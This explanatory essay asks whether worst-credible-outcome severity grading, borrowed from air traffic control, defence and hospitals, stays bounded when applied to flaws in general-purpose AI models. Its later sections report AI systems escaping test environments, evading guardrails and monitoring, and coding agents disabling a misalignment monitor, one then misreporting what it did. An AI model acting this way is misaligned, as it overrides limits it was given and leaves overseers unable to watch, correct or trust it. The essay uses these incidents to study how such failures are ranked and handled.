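# Whether worst-credible-outcome grading stays bounded for general-purpose AI systems

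## What is worst-credible-outcome grading, and what limits it in the fields that use it?

Worst-credible-outcome grading scores a danger by the worst result that could reasonably have followed from it, whether or not anyone was harmed. Air traffic agencies, armed forces and hospitals use versions of it to decide which problems to look at first. Its appeal is clearest when nobody was hurt. If two airliners pass a hundred metres apart, this method ranks the event near the top, whereas a score based on actual injuries would rank it level with a late departure.

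Severity is how bad a harm is, regardless of how likely it is. A death is more severe than a bruise, even though bruises are far more common. A hazard is any condition, event or circumstance that could induce an accident. This broad definition comes from *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (air traffic management), published in 2001 by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and also known as ESARR 4. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

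Any event or hazard has many possible outcomes, and worst-credible-outcome grading rates it by the gravest one that could reasonably follow. Suppose a driver runs a red light at a quiet junction. The most probable outcome is that nothing happens. The worst credible outcome is a fatal collision with a car on the cross street. The worst conceivable outcome, the gravest that anyone can imagine, is a collision with a petrol tanker that explodes beside a school. Most people would grade the driver on the collision with the car and leave out the tanker, but it is harder to say what rule they are following. Each field that uses the method has had to find some such rule.

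### Grading one near miss

One widely taught version is the Event Risk Classification (ERC), which an aviation working group called ARMS developed around 2008, mainly for airlines. The grader answers two questions about an event that has already happened, according to *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a guide from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency.

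In a hypothetical but ordinary incident, a crew cleared to climb to 10,000 feet sets 11,000 by mistake and climbs through its assigned level towards an aircraft crossing above. The controller spots the wrong altitude on the radar display and orders the crew back down. The two aircraft pass closer than the rules allow, and everyone lands safely.

The grader first asks what the most credible accident would have been if the event had turned into one. In this case it is a mid-air collision, which belongs in the top row of the matrix. The distance at which the aircraft passed does not affect the answer because, according to the slides in ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, the grader has to judge the accident itself, not an intermediate point leading to it.

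The grader then asks how effective the remaining barriers were, meaning anything that could still have stopped the event from becoming the accident. Three barriers stood between the wrong altitude and a collision: the controller, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the pilots, who might have seen the other aircraft. In clear daylight, with a controller who noticed within seconds, these barriers were strong. The score would be higher if the same event happened at night in cloud, with the controller busy elsewhere, and only a last-second command from the onboard system separated the two aircraft. The most credible accident would still be a mid-air collision, but the remaining barriers would be much weaker.

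The two answers pick out a box in a four-by-four matrix whose bottom row counts as a single box. Scores rise roughly exponentially from 1 for a benign event to 2,500 for the worst, and ICAO's guide sorts them into green, yellow and red bands. The calculation leaves out the chance that a crew would set the wrong altitude, because the crew did set it. ICAO counts this as a strength because a grader who looks only at past events doesn't have to guess how likely the event was, which is one of the most subjective parts of using an ordinary risk matrix.

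ERC's first question is about the most credible accident, whereas other schemes use the worst credible one. ICAO calls the difference subtle, but it has large effects. Stuart Grimsey, a consultant at the aviation firm Baines Simmons, writes that if graders used the worst credible outcome in ERC, every event they triaged would end up in the top row. For example, the most credible accident after a hard landing is a damaged undercarriage and perhaps some injuries. But hard landings have also ended in fire and dozens of deaths, so a strict grader could hardly call that outcome incredible, and the hard landing would get the same severity grade as a near-collision. When nearly every event gets the top grade, the grades no longer sort events, which is called saturation. Grimsey is writing from practice and gives no count of events, but his point follows from the design of the matrix. The barrier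 question would still spread events across the four boxes of the top row, but the severity question would no longer separate them.

### What supplies the limit

Some schemes grade by the worst credible outcome and still give different cases different grades, and ESARR 4 is the best documented. It covers changes that an air traffic provider plans to make to the equipment, procedures or people's tasks in its own system. Before grading anything, the provider has to define the boundaries and functions of the part it is changing and the environment in which that part will operate. EUROCONTROL defines that environment to include the organisation of the airspace, the services, the technology, the ambient conditions and the people. A note under the severity table ties the grade to this environment: "The worst credible effect in the environment of operations determines the severity class."

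The same fault can therefore get different grades in different places. Losing the radar picture for two minutes is a nuisance over a quiet rural sector at night, but it may be a serious incident over a major hub at six in the evening. The grader only has to consider the airspace recorded in the file.

EUROCONTROL gives examples for each class as fixed points on the scale. In the table, "separation" means the distance the rules require between aircraft.

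| Class in EUROCONTROL's scheme | Examples of the effect on operations |
|---|---|
| 1. Accidents | A mid-air collision; an aircraft under control flying into the ground; total loss of flight control |
| 2. Serious incidents | Less than half the required separation, with neither crew nor controller fully in control of the situation |
| 3. Major incidents | Less than half the required separation, but with crew or controller in control and able to recover |
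| 4. Significant incidents | A smaller loss of separation under full control; extra workload for a controller or crew |
| 5. No immediate effect on safety | No hazardous condition |

Whether an occurrence falls in class 2, 3 or 4 depends on how much room for recovery the crew and controller had, and it can fall there without anyone being harmed. EUROCONTROL's "severity" therefore covers how close the accident was as well as how bad the harm was. An effect belongs in class 1, the most severe, only when nobody could reasonably expect an independent recovery mechanism, such as surveillance or crew procedures, to prevent the accident. This test greatly limits how many effects are graded class 1.

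The text above the table in the same appendix calls for an argument showing "the most probable effect of hazards, under the worst case scenario", which sounds like a different rule from the note below the table. The two are consistent if the grader assumes the worst conditions and then works out what would most probably follow. *Methods for Setting Safety Objectives*, EUROCONTROL's companion guide to safety assessment, supports this reading. It defines "worst" as the most unfavourable conditions, such as extremely high traffic or extreme weather disruption. "Credible" means that it is not unreasonable to expect that combination of conditions within the operational lifetime of the system.

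Graders can judge whether an outcome is credible by comparing how often it is expected with the system's lifetime. For a system that will run for thirty years, the assessment should include a storm expected once in twenty years but not a coincidence expected once in ten thousand. Under the guide's rules of thumb, assessors should consider the most critical phase of flight and adverse conditions within the normal range. They generally need not assume that several unrelated failures happen at once, though they may examine such a combination if it looks probable.

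According to the guide, no universal set of rules separates a worst credible case from a pile-up of unrelated rare events. The term "credible" is partly subjective, and assessors should reduce that subjectivity with field data and written reasons. EUROCONTROL kept the word because people were already using it, though "realistic" or "reasonable" would have served as well. The guide leaves open the philosophical question of what makes an outcome credible, which practitioners have worked around for decades.

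### Letting likelihood choose the outcome

The same guide also contains a method for using arithmetic to pick the worst credible case. The guide's reasoning is that the worst effect of a hazard is often an accident, but so many barriers may stand in the way that the accident is a poor basis for setting requirements. The organisation wants the effect that contributes most to the risk.

The calculation runs as follows. For each class of severity the organisation fixes a safety target, *ST*, the highest frequency of such effects that it will tolerate. For each effect the assessor estimates *Pe*, the probability that the hazard, once present, leads to that effect. A hazard that arises *F* times an hour produces the effect *F* × *Pe* times an hour. To keep this at or below *ST*, *F* must be no greater than *ST* / *Pe*. The assessor works out the ratio for every effect and takes the smallest, which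 becomes the safety objective, *SO*, the maximum frequency at which anyone will accept the hazard:

*SO* = min (*ST* / *Pe*)

In an invented example, a hazard leads to a collision one time in a million and to a major incident one time in ten. The organisation will tolerate one collision in 100 million hours and one major incident in 100,000 hours. The hazard can then arise once in 100 hours without exceeding the collision limit, but only once in 10,000 hours without exceeding the major incident limit. The major incident sets the stricter limit on the hazard, so it is the worst credible case, rather than the collision. If removing a few barriers raises the chance of a collision to one in a thousand, the collision limit allows the hazard only once in 100,000 hours, and the collision becomes the worst credible case.

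This is the clearest answer any field has given to the question of where to stop. Very remote outcomes drop out without anyone having to declare them incredible, because their small probability makes their limit a loose one. But assessors need to know *Pe*, and EUROCONTROL's guide lists among the method's limitations that they cannot always calculate these probabilities, especially where a barrier depends on people or software. Otherwise, they may use a simpler method, in which an expert chooses the worst credible effect directly and the probability has, in the guide's word, "somehow" entered the choice. Much everyday grading works like this, and the limit is then only as good as the expert's familiarity with the system.

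### Aircraft size, barriers and anchored scales

Other schemes narrow the possible outcomes before the grader considers probability. Under the rules in EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, which come from a 2020 EU regulation, the grader determines the most likely type of accident to which the occurrence could have escalated, and then a category for potential loss of life, which depends partly on the aircraft's size and its proximity to populated areas. Both steps limit the outcomes a grader can consider, because an aeroplane can crash in only so many ways and has a known number of seats.

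Existing barriers also limit which outcomes count as credible. *Common Safety Method on Risk Evaluation*, a standard from CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, uses the credible worst case given existing safety barriers, including those outside the system under assessment. *Event Risk Scoring*, from the risk consultancy DNV, applies the same idea to incidents. The user imagines a reasonably foreseeable path from the event to an accident, then counts the controls along that path that did not fail. Both methods require a list of the barriers. ICAO considers this a limitation of ERC, because an organisation must first build a barrier model suited to its own domain. ICAO also notes that ERC assumes a linear chain from cause to accident, and that its developers never envisaged its use outside aviation.

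Military and medical graders rely more on the scale itself. The US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), defines four severity categories by countable harms. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Negligible" covers an injury that causes no lost workdays and a loss below $100,000. These definitions spare graders from arguing about what the category names mean. They help less in deciding how far down a chain of consequences to look, since almost any injury can, with enough bad luck, lead to a death.

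Hospital safety staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs use a matrix called the Safety Assessment Code to decide which events need a full investigation. If an event harmed a patient, staff grade the patient's actual condition. If it was a near miss, which the department calls a close call, they grade a reasonable worst case. Staff who interrupt a suicide attempt would grade the event as catastrophic, because the patient could reasonably have died. They then combine the severity with how often such events occur. The word "reasonable" limits the grade here as "credible" does in air traffic control, and staff judge what is reasonable for a particular patient on a particular ward.

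### The small cut

Worst-credible-outcome grading of medical devices can quickly lose its limit when that limit depends only on the word "credible". A device with a rough edge can nick a nurse's finger, the cut can become infected, and the infection can lead to sepsis (the body's life-threatening overreaction to infection), which can kill. People have died this way. An assessor who has to record the worst credible harm, and who reads "credible" as "it has happened", must therefore give the rough edge the same grade as a pacemaker that stops. The same reasoning applies to every device with a corner.

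Assessors who resist this accept that a cut can lead to a fatal infection. Some hold that the grade should reflect the harm that usually follows from such a cut, which means grading by the most probable outcome again. Others would list the fatal infection as a separate harm with its own tiny probability. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, lets them do this by splitting the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that the situation then leads to harm. The second chance is equivalent to EUROCONTROL's *Pe* and solves the problem in the same way, provided that somebody can estimate it. For infected cuts, assessors could estimate it from hospital records.

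The dispute is about an object with one function, a known group of users and a long clinical history, so some of the method's trouble with AI models existed before it was applied to them.

### Events and flaws

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, are AI models that can do many kinds of task and that developers build into many products. Researchers who study harm from AI have adopted much of the vocabulary of accident investigation, including a distinction that is important for grading.

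Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and distinguished issues from incidents. An issue, or flaw, is a condition of the system that becomes a precondition for incidents once it meets an outside environment. An incident is an event, either a harm event or a near miss. They add that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025, and they do not claim that theirs is ready for practical use.

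*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) had used somewhat different categories. Hoffmann and Frase developed its framework after annotating about 100 cases from a public database of AI incidents. The framework defines a "harm issue" as a case where harm did not occur but there was a reasonable probability that it could have, and a near miss as a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. "Reasonable probability" is a familiar kind of limit. Hoffmann and Frase left severity for a later version, so the framework can classify a near miss but not yet grade it.

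Wei and Heim's distinction is the more useful one for grading because it separates cases by whether anyone knows the setting. An event is one occurrence in one setting, while a flaw is a standing weakness that can show up in any setting. Suppose a general-purpose model sometimes gets units wrong and writes grams where it should write milligrams. A home cook asks it to scale up a recipe, and it calls for 500 grams of saffron instead of 500 milligrams. The cook notices the error and corrects it. This is an event, and both ERC questions have answers. The most credible bad outcome is a ruined dish or a large bill for saffron, and the remaining barrier, a cook who knows what saffron costs, is strong. A grader would choose the bottom row without hesitation.

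Grading the flaw itself, the model's tendency to confuse units, is different from grading the cook's case. Nobody can yet say what the most credible accident is, because that depends on who is asking for what quantity, and nobody can list the barriers. The same slip might appear in a homework exercise, a customs form or a drug dose, and this openness leads to the argument that the grade has no limit.

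Aviation also has standing weaknesses, but ICAO limits ERC to events that have occurred. A score applies to one event, not to all events like it, and the method is not valid for assessing risks in advance. For continuing problems, the ARMS group built a separate tool, the Safety Issue Risk Assessment, which considers how well an organisation can prevent a dangerous situation, keep it from escalating, recover from it and minimise the losses. Even a safety issue is tied to a setting, however, because ICAO defines it as one or more hazards showing up in a specific context, such as de-icing problems in one aircraft type or flights to one demanding airport.

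EUROCONTROL keeps a similar division. Under ESARR 2, its requirement for reporting occurrences, air traffic providers grade events after the fact, and *Risk Assessment of Incidents and ATM Specific Occurrences* lists their most probable consequences and likelihood of recurrence among the things to assess. Under ESARR 4, providers grade hazards by their worst credible effect before anything has gone wrong. A weakness can therefore be graded before it causes an event, and air traffic engineers do this whenever they change a system, using a written description of its operational environment. A developer grading a flaw in a general-purpose model has no such description unless someone decides which deployment to describe.

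### Two tests of a bounded grade

To call a grade "bounded" could mean either of two things, and it helps to test for them separately.

To pass the stopping test, graders must be able to say where the chain of consequences ends and give a reason that a second grader could check. Such reasons include "the aircraft has 180 seats", "the onboard system would have had to fail as well, and nothing connects the two failures", and "this combination of weather and traffic will not occur within thirty years". "That seems far-fetched" may well be true, but a second grader could not check it.

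The sorting test is whether the grades still separate serious cases from minor ones. An organisation can run it on its own records by counting the share of cases in the top grade. There is no correct share, and a field that deals mostly with grave dangers should expect a high one, but if hard landings and near-collisions get the same grade, the scale has saturated.

A scheme can give graders a clear stopping point and still fail to separate cases. If ERC's first question used the worst credible outcome, graders would know to stop at the loss of the aircraft and everyone aboard, but by Grimsey's account they would still put every event in the top row. Similarly, the chain from the small cut ends with the death of one person, so the grade can't distinguish a rough edge from a failed pacemaker. The reverse failure is harder to notice. A panel that grades by instinct may spread its cases neatly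 over five levels, and the problem will only show when another panel grades the same cases differently.

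## Why might the limit fail for a general-purpose model?

No single setting limits the grade of a flaw in a general-purpose model, so a grader has to consider every deployment context, meaning every combination of user, task, tools and checks on the output. A severity grade that names no deployment context is context-free. A short argument seems to show that context-free grades will keep rising until nearly every flaw is at the top of the scale.

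### The argument and its formula

The argument has four premises:

1. The grade of a flaw is the highest severity among the outcomes that are credible in any context where the flaw can show up.
2. Adding a context can raise this maximum or leave it alone, but can never lower it.
3. People use a general-purpose model so often that even rare contexts become credible.
4. Graders ask what an error could contribute to, which covers far more outcomes than what it could cause.

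If all four premises are true, putting a model into new products can raise the grades of its flaws but never lower them, even if the model itself doesn't change. The premise about adding contexts follows from arithmetic. Ten million harmless recipes would lower an average but not a maximum, while a single new user in an intensive care unit can raise the maximum.

The premise about rare contexts needs a rule for when an outcome is credible. The simplest rule counts how often people should expect it. Let *N* be the number of times a year that the model makes the error, *q_c* the share of those errors that occur in context *c*, and *h_c* the chance that an error there does a particular harm. The context counts if

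*N* × *q_c* × *h_c* ≥ 1

which means that the harm should happen at least once a year on average. A cut-off like this is a credibility threshold, the test an outcome must pass before it counts in the grade. Once a year is a convenient choice, and other thresholds are possible. If *s_c* is the severity of the harm in context *c*, the grade is

*G* = max { *s_c* : *N* × *q_c* × *h_c* ≥ 1 }

The first two factors, *N* × *q_c*, give the exposure, which is how often a situation arises where the error can do harm. Exposure depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for, so it can grow while the flaw stays the same.

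### The wrong unit at two sizes

Suppose the invented model that confuses units makes 1 million wrong-unit errors a year, that 1 in 1,000 of them happens in a clinic, and that 1 in 10,000 of those clinic errors leads to a death. The model then makes 1,000 clinic errors a year, and the expected number of deaths is 0.1. That is below the threshold, so death stays out of the grade. If use and errors both grow a hundredfold, the expected number of deaths rises to 10 a year, so death now counts and the grade jumps.

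Each error still has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody. The grade changed when the number of errors passed 10 million a year, which is 1 / (*q_c* × *h_c*). If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one death in a year rises from about 10% to near certainty.

Other settings have other crossing points. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Setting | Share of the errors (*q_c*) | Harm | Chance of the harm per error (*h_c*) | Errors a year at which the harm counts |
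|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home cooking | 1 in 10 | A wasted meal | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Freight paperwork | 1 in 100 | A loss of $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Clinics | 1 in 1,000 | A death | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million |
| Water treatment | 1 in 1 million | More than 100 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 100 billion |

At a million wrong-unit errors a year, the worst credible outcome is the $50,000 loss, and at 100 million it is the death. The mass poisoning becomes credible only if the model makes 100 billion of these errors a year, or about twelve for every person alive. Because *N* is finite, the grade has a limit at any given level of use, though the limit rises as use grows. The formula therefore doesn't show that every imaginable outcome eventually counts.

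A hundred million errors a year is conceivable. According to figures OpenAI published in 2025, cited in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. That small share is still roughly 500,000 people, which implies some 700 million weekly users. If one in seven of them met a wrong-unit error once a year, *N* would be 100 million.

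Aviation uses similar arithmetic, but for one system in one place. Suppose the 100,000 clinical errors in the invented example are spread evenly across 10,000 clinics, ten to each. Each clinic should then expect a death from this flaw once in a thousand years. A safety officer at one clinic who correctly applied EUROCONTROL's test of what is reasonable to expect within a system's lifetime would leave death out of the credible outcomes. The developer, correctly applying the same test to all the clinics together, expects ten deaths a year and has to include it.

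The clinic example also shows a weakness in the formula, which tests each context separately. If an assessor treats every clinic as its own context, none reaches the threshold, and the grade leaves out ten deaths a year. The fix is to add up the expected harms over all contexts with the same severity and test the total. This strengthens the original argument, because thousands of settings that are each far below the threshold can now reach it together.

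### Causing and contributing

The limit also depends on whether the question asks what an error could cause or what it could contribute to. Suppose the invented chance of 1 in 10,000 covers only deaths that the wrong unit was enough to cause. In other cases the wrong unit contributes to the death along with other failures, such as when a nurse at the end of a double shift copies the dose, the vial's label is ambiguous, and somebody has silenced the pump's alarm. If those deaths count too, the chance might be 1 in 1,000. Death then enters the grade at 1 million errors a year instead of 10 million, so changing the verb has the same effect as a tenfold increase in use.

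Graders could insist on the stricter verb and ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Gomez and colleagues put this kind of causation test first in an eight-criterion procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. When they worked through real incidents, they found two for which the question had no answer at the level of a single interaction. These were psychological harm to people who talk to chatbots and the mass production of deepfake images of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues could assess them only by grouping many small interactions with a common root cause. An assessor who cannot group cases must either drop them or use the looser verb.

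Keeping separate records for the two verbs is easier. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, gives each incident direct, indirect and inferred ratings for each of ten kinds of harm. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) use these ratings to measure how concentrated each kind of harm is, and they warn that combining the three pathways into one number loses information. A worst-case grade that takes the highest of an incident's thirty ratings has this problem, because nobody can tell whether that rating came from something the system did or from something an annotator inferred.

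### Errors with no path to grave harm

The argument assumes that almost every flaw could lead to a grave outcome, which is not always true. A model that wrongly capitalises the names of the seasons could do so a trillion times in letters and essays without hurting anybody. Here *h_c* is zero, so the product is zero however large *N* becomes.

An assessor might object that the same model writes software, that one misplaced capital letter can stop a program, and that the program might run a ventilator. This describes a path to harm but doesn't give its probability, which the formula requires. That probability would have to include the chance that nobody ran the program before connecting it to a patient, which is very small because a program that won't start is hard to overlook. For many flaws, then, the path is either absent or so improbable that no realistic amount of use would bring it over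 the threshold. The wrong-unit error is different because it can lead to a wrong dose in a few ordinary steps.

### People who catch the error

Human checks lower *h_c*. Suppose the invented clinics had no pharmacists, and each now hires one who catches 99 of every 100 wrong doses. The chance of a death per error falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. At 100,000 errors a year, expected deaths fall from 10 to 0.1, and death no longer counts toward the grade. Use would have to grow a hundredfold to bring expected deaths back to 10.

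Coverage is rarely complete, however. If 1 clinical error in 100 still reaches a patient with no pharmacist in between, those 1,000 errors account for 0.1 expected deaths a year, about as many as the 0.099 from the 99,000 checked errors. Fivefold growth in use would then bring the death back into the grade. The pharmacist's catch rate of 99 in 100 may not hold either, since a pharmacist who has seen the model get a thousand doses right has less reason to check the next one carefully.

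These sums work because the numbers are invented. With real models, nobody knows *q_c* and *h_c* precisely. If their true product could be a hundred times larger or smaller than the invented 1 in 10 million, the death would enter the grade somewhere between 100,000 and 1 billion errors a year. Both sizes in the example, 1 million and 100 million errors a year, fall inside that range, so two careful assessors could look at the same model in the same year and disagree about whether a death belongs in the grade.

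### A scale with a top

Every grade is bounded in the sense that it cannot go above the top of its scale. If the limit fails, grades crowd together at the top, as software security teams have found with their severity scores.

A scale saturates sooner when its top category starts at a lower level of harm. In the US military's system-safety standard, one death is enough for the top category. On that scale, the invented wrong-unit flaw reaches the top at 10 million errors a year. Any other flaw that passes the threshold for a single death gets the same grade, so a grader could not rank the wrong-unit flaw below one that could kill thousands.

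*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI risk experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, uses a five-level scale with a much higher top. Its catastrophic level starts above 1 million deaths or at $100 billion in losses. The invented harms in the table above would fall on four different levels. The wasted meal is negligible, the $50,000 loss is minor, the single death is substantial (1 to 99 casualties), and the mass poisoning is severe. This scale would take much longer to saturate, but it groups small disasters together, so a flaw that kills one person a year gets the same grade as one that kills ninety.

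MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, has published the instructions for the scale. If several types of harm were possible, the experts had to use the highest severity level. This applies the same maximum rule across kinds of harm instead of contexts. The rule did not by itself push every rating to the top level, because the experts also had to spread 100 points over the five levels according to how likely they thought each one was.

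### What 272 experts judged likely

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. The experts estimated the severity of harm over the next five years in 24 domains of AI risk, such as fraud, loss of privacy, and weapons and cyberattacks. Each expert rated only the domains they knew, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters.

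Assuming that governments and companies did nothing beyond their existing practices, the experts on average estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of the 24 domains and more than 5% in all 24. Their average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, the domain for AI systems that could help cause mass harm. Assuming practical and cost-effective safety measures instead, their average estimates stayed above 10% in five domains and were at least 5% in every domain.

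Whether the grades saturate depends heavily on the cut-off for "credible" and on the scenario. If "credible" means at least a 10% chance in five years, three quarters of the domains get the top grade, and at 5% all of them do. With the safety measures in place, only five domains get the top grade at the 10% threshold. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference level for comparing domains, and they warn that small changes to the definitions on the scale could move individual domains across it.

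The figures are also beliefs, since no one has recorded how often events like these happen. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists without a track record in forecasting, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. They add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose fit for grading, because if the true chance for dangerous capabilities were ten times lower, it would be about 2%, well under either cut-off.

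Even if the probabilities are accurate, they are a poor guide to the grade of any one flaw. The wrong-unit error would probably belong in the domain of false or misleading information, which covers AI systems that inadvertently give people incorrect information. The experts gave that domain a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, but their estimate covers everything false that any AI system might tell anyone in five years. A model that turns milligrams of saffron into grams contributes almost nothing to it. Since a domain includes a huge number of flaws and contexts, its worst case can be catastrophic while almost every flaw in it is minor. In their introduction, Saeri and colleagues make the related point that one technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

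The study is better evidence about the people who would do the grading. When informed people were asked about broad categories with no setting specified, they put real weight on the worst level in almost every category. Their average scores for the most severe categories ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale. A panel that graded flaws by category and without contexts would probably produce grades that are just as bunched.

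### More reports than anyone can handle

Saturation matters most when reports arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisory body in this position. The simulation generates an average of 42 reports a month, of which 25 come from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing and 5 from experts. Each report has a processing cost, an accessibility score between 0 and 1 for how easily someone could run into the problem, and a figure for potential damage. The supervisor's budget covers half of the average monthly processing cost.

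A simulation study compared four ways of choosing which reports to handle, running each 100 times over 15 simulated months. Handling reports in order of arrival addressed an average potential damage of 181 per processed report, and choosing at random addressed 205. Taking the highest priority scores first raised the average to 559, about three times the figure for order of arrival. A variant that also spread attention over different types of risk reached 458.

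Much of this result comes from the assumptions. A policy that selects on potential damage will find more of it, and the size of the gap depends on the long-tailed distribution that Cebrian and colleagues chose for damage, in which a few reports are far worse than the rest. They set the parameters to qualitatively resemble earlier studies and describe the simulation as a simplified model. They also applied the method to 152,296 toxic conversations from a collection of real ChatGPT logs, but took the potential damage from a toxicity classifier. The classifier measures how offensive text is, so it scores an insult high and politely worded advice to take the wrong dose close to zero.

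None of the simulation's four policies represents a saturated damage scale, but the effect on the queue follows from its priority formula. A report with accessibility *a* and potential damage *d* gets a priority score of log (1 + *a* × *d*), so if every report gets the same top value for *d*, only accessibility separates them. In the model, user reports have an average accessibility of about 0.71 and expert reports about 0.29. Expert reports also take about five times as many resources to process. A supervisor with a saturated scale would therefore work through the common complaints that take few resources and leave the expert reports waiting, although in this model those describe the worst dangers.

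The simulation also suggests a risk for supervisors whose grades do distinguish between reports. In a version with feedback, sources that saw their reports ignored sent fewer, so reports from users and crowdsourcing declined while experts sent more. Security problems became rarer, but problems with content moderation and user experience came back.

Real volumes may be far larger than 42 reports a month. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months in which frontier models took steps that evaluators would consider problematic. In some, models got around guardrails, escaped from closed test environments or tried to bypass monitoring. Her unnamed sources said that some of the incidents happened in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, that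 the count includes unsuccessful attempts, and that most incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

Mills explains the number with the premise about rare contexts. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small rate of misbehaviour produces a long list. In one experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping the test environment, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would yield 15,000 attempts.

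None of this shows that the companies' grades have saturated. Mills's sources said the incidents range in severity, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face the most severe OpenAI had seen, so somebody is ranking them. But so many cases caused no known harm that reviewers can't rank them by actual injury, and have to decide which to read first by judging what each could have led to. If they graded every escape attempt by the worst thing an escaped model could contribute to, tens of thousands of cases would get the same grade.

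### Events with a known setting

The argument is weakest when applied to events, because an event has already happened in one context, so the premise about adding contexts does not apply. The cook with the saffron recipe is in a kitchen, and wider use of the model will not put that recipe in an intensive care unit.

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show that people do give lower grades to events of an alarming type. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), coding agents twice disabled a monitor that watches for misaligned behaviour. In the first case, a researcher told an agent not to send messages, and the agent took this to cover the monitor's warnings. In the second, an agent removed the monitor while moving code, then gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI detected each incident on the day it happened, and neither reached P0, the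 top severity level.

If an AI agent switches off its own monitor, the worst conceivable outcome could be almost anything. But OpenAI's staff were dealing with particular tasks on the company's own systems, and in the first case the monitor kept running and recording its findings. The drawback of grading both incidents below P0 was that the system did not automatically stop the agents' work. OpenAI has since changed its automatic reviewer so that it can halt work that disables monitoring, which suggests that the company found the earlier response too weak.

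Gomez and colleagues ran a somewhat broader test, putting ten documented AI incidents through their procedure, which sorts cases into "escalate", "alert" and "discard". Five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. They chose the ten to cover the gravest areas, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the results do not show how often ordinary incidents would be escalated. They also did the sorting themselves, and a second team might have sorted differently. Even so, cases chosen for their gravity did not all end up in one class. The procedure discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, although a grader who asked only what the AI could have contributed to would surely have put it near the top.

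One of the two alerts shows how much a grade can depend on whether people grade actual or possible harm. A platform for AI agents had left a database exposed. The actual harm was at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the weakness. Gomez and colleagues could name the platform, the database and what an attacker would have gained, so others could check the basis for the higher grade.

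Their procedure had more trouble with harms that have no beginning or end, such as the slow effect of chatbots on the mental health of a small share of users. Two of its criteria are whether the harm is spreading and whether it crosses borders, and a harm that is always present in every country always meets both. Gomez and colleagues conclude that if supervisors treat this as a standing trigger, escalation "becomes meaningless", and if they don't, a serious risk stays invisible. The invented wrong-unit flaw would cause the same difficulty because it has no date or location, and somebody somewhere is reading a quantity in the wrong unit for as long as the model remains in use.

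## When is a possible outcome credible enough to count?

The grades in the invented example depended on a credibility cut-off of one expected case a year. With a cut-off of one case a century, the clinic death would have counted toward the grade at 100,000 errors a year instead of 10 million. A grader who distrusts such numbers needs another test. The candidates are a minimum probability, a precedent, a causal path that somebody can trace step by step, and a comparison with other possibilities.

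Scholars of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act on grave threats before the proof is complete, have argued over similar tests for decades. Hopster observes that they all seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm, not a far-fetched one. They disagree about what makes a possibility realistic.

### What official definitions leave open

Governments have mostly chosen a word, such as "plausibly", and left others to decide how to test for it. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. An incident occurs when the system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities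 or the environment. They don't specify how plausible the incident must be or how indirectly the system may lead to harm.

Under these definitions, the cook's near miss with 500 grams of saffron is an AI hazard, because Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards and financial loss as harm to property. The wrong-unit flaw itself is a *serious* AI hazard because, like a great many other flaws, it could plausibly lead, indirectly, to a death. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD post introducing the definitions, explains that they deliberately leave each jurisdiction to decide which hazards to address. That makes sense for a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't help anyone rank two hazards.

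The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar gap. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition repeats "reasonably foreseeable" without explaining it. A parent who asks a recipe assistant how much paracetamol to give a child is misusing it in a foreseeable way. It is less clear whether one could foresee a waterworks engineer asking the same assistant about chlorine.

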